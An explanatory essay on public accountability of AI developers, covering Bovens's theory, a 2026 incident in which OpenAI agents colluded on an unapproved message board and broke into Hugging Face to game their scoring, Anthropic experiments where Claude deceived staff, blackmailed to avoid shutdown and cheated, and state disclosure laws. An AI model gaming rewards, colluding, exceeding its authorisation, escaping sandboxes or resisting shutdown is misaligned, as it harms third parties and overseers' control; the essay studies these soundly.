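# Should AI developers be publicly accountable for the risks their systems create?

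## What it means to hold an AI developer accountable

An AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models, not the businesses and people who use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the largest. They build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which can write software, do research and, when run as agents, carry out long series of actions on computers with little supervision. These models can also cause damage, by accident or through misuse, and may harm people who never bought the product. Governments, courts, campaigners and several heads of AI companies therefore argue over whether developers should have to answer to the public for the risks they create.

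Hardly anyone in this debate opposes accountability as such. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that it is one of the "golden concepts that no one can be against". People use the word so broadly, for openness, fairness, efficiency and good behaviour in general, that it no longer helps anyone tell whether a given official or organisation is accountable. Bovens proposed a narrower meaning that can be checked against the facts of a case.

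### An actor and a forum

In this narrower sense, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a court, a parliament, a regulator, an auditor or sometimes a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The actor must be obliged to explain itself, so an account given only when and how it likes does not count. The obligation need not come from a statute. Officials who face the press are under an informal obligation, and an organisation that submits to a voluntary audit has imposed one on itself. The actor must also explain itself to a particular forum that can question it, so making information public is not enough. Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them, arguing that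 the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The sanction need not be imposed, since a court that acquits a defendant has still held the defendant to account. The forum that asks the questions also need not be the one that punishes. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot sanction anyone but reports to a parliament that can.

Bovens had public officials in mind, particularly those of the European Union. A minister answers to parliament because parliament delegated the minister's power, but nobody delegated to OpenAI the power to train a model. The definition still fits a private company, since courts hold people to account without having delegated anything to them. But it doesn't specify the source of a company's duty to explain itself. That duty can come from a law, a contract, a subpoena, or pressure so strong that the company has to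 respond.

Accountability is public when the forum is the public or acts for it, and when outsiders can see both the explanation and the judgement. Bovens (2005) accepted that the general public could be a forum, but a "virtual" one. In the 2007 article, he doubted that citizens' panels and interest groups are full forums, because they often cannot judge or sanction anybody. A developer that declares itself answerable to humanity has the same problem, because humanity as a whole cannot question it.

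Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability.

People are responsible for outcomes that result from their choices or fall under their duties. An engineer who runs a risky test without monitoring is responsible for that decision even if nobody ever asks about it, but becomes accountable for it only when somebody can ask.

Transparency means making information available. When a developer publishes its new model's safety test results, anyone can read them, but readers can't demand the tests that the company left out. A forum needs such information to hold the developer accountable, but the information doesn't give it the power to do so.

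Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise remedy it. If an AI agent wrecks a shop's booking system and a court orders the developer to pay for repairs, the developer is liable. A lawsuit can also make the developer explain its actions, though a company that settles early may pay without explaining anything. A legislative committee may get a full explanation without anyone paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often mistake liability for all of responsibility, and so lose sight of the duty to answer for what one did.

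### Answering for a risk

When an AI system has caused harm, there is a victim, a date and a loss, and the forum has to settle who caused the loss and what it was worth. When there is only a risk, nobody has been hurt yet, so the forum has to judge how the developer behaved and how likely harm was.

A clean record is weak evidence that a developer is careful or that its risks are low. Suppose one developer tests its systems so carelessly that it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, while a careful competitor has a 0.1 per cent chance. After five years, the careless company still has a 95 per cent chance of having had no disaster, against 99.5 per cent for the careful one. The first company is ten times as dangerous, but the two records are very likely to be identical. A forum that waits for harm will usually learn nothing until it is too late. To tell the companies apart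 earlier, it has to look at what each one knew, which precautions it took, what its own tests showed and whether it followed its own rules. It also needs to estimate the probability of a disaster. For an event that has never happened, such estimates rest on judgement, so experts can differ by large factors without anyone being able to prove them wrong.

Bovens sees accountability as looking backwards, at what an actor has already done. Accountability for risk mostly fits this view, because a decision to run a dangerous test is a past act once somebody has taken it, and a forum can ask for the reasons whether or not harm follows. Bovens adds that people who expect hostile questions change their plans beforehand, and that some forums ask their questions early. Denmark's parliamentary committee on European affairs, for example, is known for questioning ministers before they go to negotiate in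 Brussels. He does not count control by order or prohibition as accountability when nobody has to explain or justify anything.

### Why developers are hard to hold to account

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were weakening accountability, and she described four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), a paper she co-wrote, applies the same barriers to machine learning. One barrier, the problem of "many hands," is that it is hard to say who should answer for an outcome when many people contribute to it. The others are the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable, the temptation to blame the computer, and the practice of owning software without accepting liability for it.

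Governments faced the problem of many hands long before AI developers did. Bovens describes policies that pass through so many committees that the result comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He lists four ways for a forum to respond. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, hold the person at the top to account for everyone, hold every member answerable for the whole, or judge each member on what they contributed. Blaming every member is quick but usually unjust. Judging individual contributions is the fairest method, but it requires the most inside information. With an AI model, the contributors may also be spread across several firms, since one company trains the model, another builds a product on it, others supply software and test materials, and a customer types the instruction.

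The developer has information that outsiders lack. It holds the model, the training records and the logs of what its agents did, and it may be the only party that knows an incident took place. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents involving AI agents may never become public (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

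A model can also behave in ways that nobody chose, because developers do not write its behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Sometimes the model finds a way to earn the reward that its trainers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer can then say truthfully that no employee told the model to do what it did, but that does not explain why people at the company chose to train, test and supervise the model as they did.

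### The break-in at Hugging Face

All of these difficulties arose together in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack software, using a set of test problems called ExploitGym, and had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. It intended many of the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 went on to join the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI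 never planned to release.

OpenAI did not notice at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and staff linked the attack to the company's agents on 20 July. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, within about a day of understanding it but more than a week after the attack had ended.

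A full account did not appear until 26 August. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that industry executives were pressing for details and that OpenAI had promised a report without giving a date. The delay had some justification, because the early explanation was partly wrong. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test solutions, and labelled its findings preliminary. METR concluded that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

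The August account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), openly describes missed warnings. In late May, one internal team had seen an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who handled it did not know what that team had seen, and testing resumed. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company. Outside the company, the supplier of third-party software with undiscovered flaws also played a part, as did the makers of ExploitGym, who had unintentionally included problems that were impossible to solve as set. The agents' own actions make responsibility still harder to assign. One agent noted in its written reasoning that a step was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted an instruction to do so.

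OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". That is accurate as far as anyone has shown, but the same document lists decisions that humans did make. OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' reasoning and did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A developer can be held accountable for those decisions, and California's attorney general based a lawsuit on them in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

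METR came closest to questioning OpenAI from the inside. Its team spent six days on site, spoke at some length with nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The original plan was for two days and fewer records, but OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided more data after the team pointed out gaps. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

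OpenAI set the terms, however. It limited the investigators to dates that excluded the earlier message boards in training and a later intrusion into its own systems. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. There was too much material for people to read, so the team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing.

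The largest gap was in what METR examined. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether it had investigated properly or whether its remedies would work. METR could therefore judge the models' behaviour but had no mandate to judge the company, which is the actor in Bovens's terms.

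Members of Congress did try to judge it, and they sought to hold the person at the top to account by writing to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Representative Greg Casar (2026) sent questions on 10 August and got a reply on 31 August that pointed largely to material already published. Two days later, Casar wrote back, "Your response was insufficient," and asked again how often OpenAI's models had obtained unauthorised internet access, how the company had rated their danger before the test, and whether it had told any government agency. He also objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote of reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, according to Axios in *Scoop: OpenAI faces Senate probe into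 Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley then invited Altman to testify on 30 September, but Altman declined, as Hawley told the hearing that Liu covered. A company can decide how much to say in response to a letter or an invitation, though Congress can compel witnesses by subpoena.

California law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and this duty might have applied to the break-in. But an official of that office told a state hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that a loss of control over a model counts when it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in injured nobody. It mattered because of what similar agents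 might do to a hospital or a bank, but much of the statute covers harm that has already happened.

OpenAI imposed the first consequences on itself. It paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, extended its monitoring and wrote clearer rules on who can stop a test. For the most serious alerts, staff must now halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures are a real burden on the company, but outsiders cannot make it keep to them. Formal consequences became possible when others went to court. A legal advocacy group sued on 29 September for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission; OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit", Liu noted. California's suit seeks to make the company change its practices and give up profits. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it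 out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

### Four policies that claim the name

People who want developers held accountable disagree about what should have happened in a case like this one, and their answers amount to four policies.

One form of accountability is disclosure and inspection. A developer would have to publish its safety plans, report serious incidents and let outsiders check its claims. Investigators like METR's would have a right to inspect the developer and would decide what to examine and when.

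When accountability means paying for harm, it works through the courts and insurance. The developer chooses its own precautions and pays for the losses when they fail. Under strict liability, OpenAI would have to compensate Hugging Face for its losses no matter how careful OpenAI had been.

A third camp would require a company to get a public authority's approval before training, testing or releasing a sufficiently dangerous model. Under that rule, the argument over ExploitGym would have taken place before the test began.

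Advocates of lighter requirements think that existing law and companies' own interest in safety already provide much of this accountability, and that new duties would slow useful technology or protect the largest firms from competition. They can point out that OpenAI admitted its part, brought in investigators and halted training before any court ordered it to.

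## How optimism and fear are argued for together

Several of the loudest calls for accountability come from people who build AI. They expect it to do enormous good and say it also frightens them. Listeners often take this for a contradiction or for advertising. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic, argued in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an October 2025 speech at a conference in Berkeley, California, that the hope and the fear come from the same beliefs.

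### Clark's argument, step by step

Clark begins with AI's capability, which he had watched improve for over a decade, mainly because researchers used more data and computing power. This happened with image recognition in 2012, then the board game Go, then OpenAI's first language models, which he saw from inside the company. He expected the trend to continue and saw no technical obstacle. Past growth doesn't guarantee future growth, but the following year went much as he predicted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026.

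Clark then points out that nobody designs these systems in detail. Developers set up the conditions for training, and the result is more complex than anything they could have planned. They find out what it can do by testing it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei explains why the tests may mislead them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released shortly before Clark's speech, could recognise some of its safety tests as tests. When researchers altered the inner workings of a test model to make it believe it was unobserved, it behaved worse. Clark adds that he is afraid whether or not a model is conscious, because something complicated is happening inside it that nobody can fully explain or predict.

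His example of unintended behaviour comes from a boat-racing video game. In December 2016, when Clark and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they described a program that had learned to play the game by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward. Its trainers wanted it to race, but because they had rewarded it for points, the boat never finished the race. It went to the middle of the course, where it drove through a barrel worth points, bounced off some walls, caught fire and came round to hit the barrel again, over and over.

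Clark sees no difference between that boat and a language model trained on some imperfect measure of helpfulness. This claims too much, since the boat's behavior isn't evidence of how often larger systems fail or how much damage they do. But it does show that a gap between the score and what people wanted can cause a failure without malice or great intelligence. METR's investigators traced the break-in at Hugging Face mainly to the same pursuit of a score.

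AI had also begun to help build its successors. In 2025, Clark described the stage it had reached as "AI that improves bits of the next AI". A couple of years earlier, AI had only made programmers slightly faster. He can't rule out that a future system might form its own ideas about how its successor should be designed, though he grants that no system does this today. His claim that AI helps build AI has held up better than this speculation, because Amodei names AI's growing role in that work as the main cause of the acceleration in 2026.

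Clark also expects trouble, saying near the end of the speech that "there will surely be some crisis". He offers no argument for this, and most of his case does not depend on it. The prediction does matter for timing, because a crisis lets politicians justify much more drastic measures than they would otherwise attempt, so he wants the public to be receiving information before one arrives.

The last part of the speech is about politics. A relative of Clark's wife, a schoolteacher, once told him about a nightmare of being stuck in traffic behind a robot car, honking and screaming, with nobody to respond. Clark thinks people in the industry spend too much time persuading others of their own list of dangers and too little hearing what others fear. He argues that labour groups, religious leaders and everyone else who will live with AI deserve "a vote over this", and that the public should make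 demands of companies. People worried about jobs should force companies to share economic data, and people worried about children's mental health should force them to monitor for harm and share what they find. To people worried about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, he says, "Force us to publish details on this."

Letting public anxiety decide what companies must reveal has a practical weakness, because people can only ask about risks they have heard of. They can ask for unemployment figures, but in June 2026 no member of the public could have asked OpenAI for records of agents passing messages on an unapproved board, because only a team inside the company had seen it happen. Clark partly addresses this by urging insiders to tell far more people what worries them before asking what worries the public. But insiders would still choose what to mention, so a law that forced disclosure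 would have to cover findings that nobody outside the companies has thought to worry about.

### What "optimism" means here

Clark's title is easy to misread because his optimism is about how far and how fast the technology will go, which leaves open whether anyone should be pleased. He defines a technology optimist as someone who thinks that people can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to do any intellectual work a person can), that it will be powerful and confusing, and that it might come soon. A technology pessimist thinks AGI is impossible.

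By that definition, many researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building smarter-than-human AI, are technology optimists. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and it predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops such AI this decade. Someone who expects rapid progress has more reason to fear losing control of AI than someone who thinks it is about to stall. Clark's optimism is one of the causes of his fear, because more capable systems can do more damage when they go wrong and rapid progress gives their makers less time to correct them.

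He is also optimistic that developers can achieve alignment, which means making the systems do what people intend, though he adds that "success isn't certain". This belief reduces fear, but it doesn't settle whether AI will be good for people, because a perfectly obedient system could still put millions out of work or help a government spy on its citizens.

The two Anthropic founders both expect very powerful AI soon, but they disagree about some of those effects, including what it will do to the labour market. In an interview published as *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark about Amodei's prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 per cent. Clark expects employment to change more slowly, and he thinks a government with a fast-growing economy could choose to pay for more teachers and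 nurses.

### From publishing to slowing down

Amodei makes the cases for optimism and fear in separate essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) described what AI could do for medicine, neuroscience, poor countries, peace and the meaning of work. In it, he explained that he usually talked about risks because they were what stood between humanity and that future. Its companion, *The Adolescence of Technology*, covers the dangers. Both essays define powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. Amodei calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The hope and the fear therefore depend on the same abilities. If AI could do a century's worth of biology in a decade, it could also help a disturbed loner make a plague, and it would be odd to believe in the first ability and dismiss the second.

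In January 2026 Amodei thought "our odds are good" if people acted decisively and carefully. But he also argued that training produces many strange behaviours, that some of them will persist, that some of those will be destructive, and that a very capable system needs only one of these to cause a disaster. This is a more modest claim than the view, which he rejected, that disaster is inevitable or that theory alone makes it probable.

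Amodei cites Anthropic's experiments with its model Claude. When researchers gave Claude training material that portrayed Anthropic as evil, it deceived the company's staff and tried to undermine them. When told it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. In a third experiment, which used real production training environments, Claude cheated on its tasks despite instructions not to, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded from its cheating that it was bad. Anthropic solved that problem by giving Claude permission to cheat. Critics object that researchers entrap the model in such experiments. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards.

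His policy at that point was cautious. Regulation burdens people who think the danger is imaginary, and he allowed that they might be right. Badly drawn rules can also waste effort without making anyone safer. He therefore wanted to begin with transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and to add stronger rules if stronger evidence appeared. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on jobs "are not enough", although nothing more had seemed possible before.

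In September Amodei asked for more: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons, the acceleration of that summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The attack is well documented, but the forecast is his own judgement, and its window runs until September 2027. Amodei said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then so limited that studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would now be worth having. He still does not want companies to stop training.

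In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that people should stay in control of the future. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They do not think alignment alone will be enough, because a perfectly aligned system might still be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

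OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control, according to a passage quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Under its proposal, AI companies would agree on limits that loosen as safety methods improve, and each would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing the next limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Stephen Downes, an education technology writer, concluded in a commentary under the same title (2026) that this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point about the proposal as it stands, because nobody could enforce the limits without those details.

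Altman, Brockman and their OpenAI colleague Ilya Sutskever had already said they wanted the public to set the limits democratically, in a statement reported in The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In 2026 many more people in the industry called for limits, and more urgently. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for a way to slow AI if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September.

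On the day of the OpenAI memo, Amodei published a second essay calling for binding law, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that no new law had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal. During that time, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. A year after Clark asked the public to make companies publish, Amodei, his chief executive, wanted the government to be able to block a company's training.

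### How an optimist can want outside checks

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the position is at least consistent. Suppose Maria thinks that AI will probably turn out well. She puts the chance of a disaster at 15 per cent if developers take no special care and 5 per cent if they do. She values a good outcome at 100 units and a world without the technology at 0. Care delays the benefits and costs money, so she values a good outcome reached carefully at only 90. The table gives the average result of each choice for disasters of three sizes.

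| Choice | Disaster costs 300 | Disaster costs 1,000 | Disaster costs 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build without special care | 40 | −65 | −365 |
| Build with care | 70.5 | 35.5 | −64.5 |

In every column, Maria thinks a good outcome is far more likely than a bad one, and she prefers careful development to careless development. If the harm from a disaster is 300, she would accept careless development but much prefers the careful kind. At 1,000, she wants the technology only if developers take care. At 3,000, she would rather nobody built it, even though she still thinks careful developers would have a 95 per cent chance of success. Her optimism doesn't settle what she should want, because that also depends on how bad a disaster would be.

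Maria still needs a reason to want outside checks, since a company might take care without them. In the case where the disaster does 300 units of damage, care is worth 40 units to the world before subtracting its average cost of 9.5. Suppose the company receives a tenth of the benefits and suffers a tenth of the damage, but bears the whole cost of care through delay and lost sales. Care is then worth 4 units to the company and costs it 9.5, so its managers could decide to take less care even if they agreed with Maria about every probability.

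The example works only if care changes the odds. Amodei centres his argument on this claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. That is plausible, though nobody has measured how much such care affects the chance of a catastrophe.

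Many AI researchers are both hopeful and fearful about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and was then the largest survey of its kind. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

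The survey is much weaker evidence of the true odds. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of something as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question, so their answers are not firm estimates. Most of the people invited did not reply, and being skilled at building AI does not prove that someone can forecast its effects. The answers also date from autumn 2023, well before the acceleration and the break-in that changed Amodei's mind.

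### How much the fear justifies

If Clark's premises are true, publication is a modest demand. It helps outsiders notice a danger, but it doesn't stop a company that decides to carry on. Even a duty to publish needs a penalty, because the company with the worst results has the strongest reason to keep quiet. Clark's "force us" therefore implies sanctions, at least for companies that don't publish.

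Amodei's January essay contains the best case for requiring only disclosure at first. Lawmakers who don't yet know how AI systems fail are likely to write rules against the wrong failures, and disclosure would show them which ones to address. This approach suits a technology whose early accidents are small and visible and leave time to legislate afterwards, but Clark and Amodei both deny that there is much time. In his June essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and warns that AI could be transformed in the years that Congress needs to act. Waiting for unmistakable evidence is dangerous if the first such evidence might be a disaster.

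Fear alone is still not enough to show that limits would help. An authority would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and use its powers competently, and developers in other countries would have to slow down too, or at least not catch up. Somebody as frightened as Clark might doubt all of this and prefer publicity and lawsuits. By November, Amodei's fear had taken him well beyond disclosure, and he was confident enough in limits to propose that governments be able to block training or release. He also wanted companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and endorses the passage on liability in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

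### If the danger is real, why build it?

Thompson put this objection to Clark. Amodei had said that letting China buy advanced chips was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson asked why American law should allow private companies to build AI for profit when it doesn't allow them to build nuclear weapons.

Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at the same time. Society has to decide which products may leave the factory, and companies should work with governments to remove the rest, as Anthropic did when it and the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested what its models knew about nuclear technology. This is a reasonable answer about misuse, but it works less well for loss of control, which was what frightened Clark in Berkeley. A model that escapes control can cause harm before anyone checks whether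 it is safe to release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Amodei gives a fuller defence. He argues that many organisations can now build powerful AI, so if a careful company stayed out, less careful ones would go ahead, and so would authoritarian states. Delay also harms people, and he writes in the September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Finally, a careful company can raise standards everywhere, in what he calls a "race to the top". Part 2 gives an example from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

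We have only Amodei's word for the recruitment story, but there is a more public example. On 12 September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work within the company with employee-like access. By the end of the month, the nonbinding White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic's example may have helped bring that about, but so may the Hugging Face attack, which had already put every developer under pressure.

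Amodei says the race to the top works best for the company in front, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that a leading company induces others to copy its speed along with its safety practices, and that by Amodei's own account it could still raise standards from second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz also thinks that even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate. If so, the strategy speeds up development without producing adequate safeguards.

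Each company can truthfully say that its rivals would build the technology anyway, so they all go ahead because of one another. This may excuse a company that keeps building while nothing restrains the rest, but it is no argument against a rule that restrains them all, and the companies now say they want one. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan attacked the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its builders can keep people safe from it. A developer who asks the government to slow the industry has already abandoned the claim of inevitability, since a law could hardly slow something inevitable.

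The claim holds up on foreign competition. An American law doesn't bind a Chinese laboratory, which is one reason Amodei calls a full pause infeasible. But this is a weaker reason not to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei himself thinks the American lead is large enough to leave room for reasonable precautions.

MIRI's researchers disagree with Amodei more fundamentally, because they don't believe the available kinds of care would work. If Maria put the chance of disaster at 80 per cent even with care, and a disaster is valued at −300, careful building would have an expected value of −222. It would then be no comfort that the careful company was in the lead. In the January essay, Amodei replies that such pessimists mistake a neat theory for proof. He says real models have a jumble of humanlike motives and do not pursue one goal single-mindedly.

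But the pessimists' argument doesn't require a system to have a single goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any mixture of goals, so a system with a hundred goals could still have reason to seek control. Amodei is more persuasive when he says that theorists have often failed to predict how models behave. But that unpredictability also counts against his own claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz fairly complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

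The companies' recent conduct gives some idea of how careful they will be when nobody compels them. In September an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that OpenAI was using for training. The company says it then paused work on its strongest models "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported. Anthropic pushed back its releases and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of both companies nevertheless think their employers can no longer safely release their strongest internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a race this close, but it is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk.

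Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and OpenAI says it would forgo superintelligence if it meant giving up human control. Each company decides for itself whether that point has come, using evidence that is mostly held by the company.

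## The view that developers should disclose and be inspected

People who favour disclosure and inspection want outsiders to see that evidence, because people can't judge a risk they don't know about. For example, the public could not have objected to the unapproved message board at OpenAI, because only insiders knew about it. The other kinds of accountability also depend on outsiders getting information. A court needs evidence that a company skipped a precaution, an insurer needs information to set its premium, and a licensing authority needs to know which systems are dangerous enough to need a licence.

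A legislature could order particular precautions instead, but it might choose the wrong ones. Suppose that in 2024 it had required developers to test every model thoroughly before public release. That rule would have seemed sensible, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. It might have made things worse if OpenAI had moved safety staff from research to release testing to comply. A duty to report what goes wrong is more likely to stay useful, because lawmakers don't have to know in advance which precaution will fail.

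A company that already tests its models can disclose the results at little extra cost, since most of the expense is in the testing. The burden falls mainly on companies that have done little testing or would rather not show their results.

### Three state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that was stricter than the later SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report became the basis of SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis described as taking a "very light-touch approach". SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

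The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns only "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore doesn't help people get the data on jobs or children's mental health that Clark wanted them to demand.

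Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. In effect, the company writes its own rules and the state enforces them. The rules can change as fast as the technology because a company can revise its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But companies also have an incentive to commit to little, because the state can penalise them for breaking their commitments but not for making weak ones. For example, a framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the company doesn't have to use any.

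When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. This second duty is the closest match to the Hugging Face attack, but the public can't read these summaries because they are exempt from the state's public records law.

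California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A disclosure law has to specify what companies must disclose, and according to a state official, the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's definition. The law provides for a yearly review of only the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers. The incident reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised summary of them each year.

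Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour. The fine alone would not change a decision about a major training run, though the company might still fear the publicity of a lawsuit or the penalties for a series of violations. The law also bars developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another role who happened to notice a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

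New York and Illinois have built on the Californian model.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
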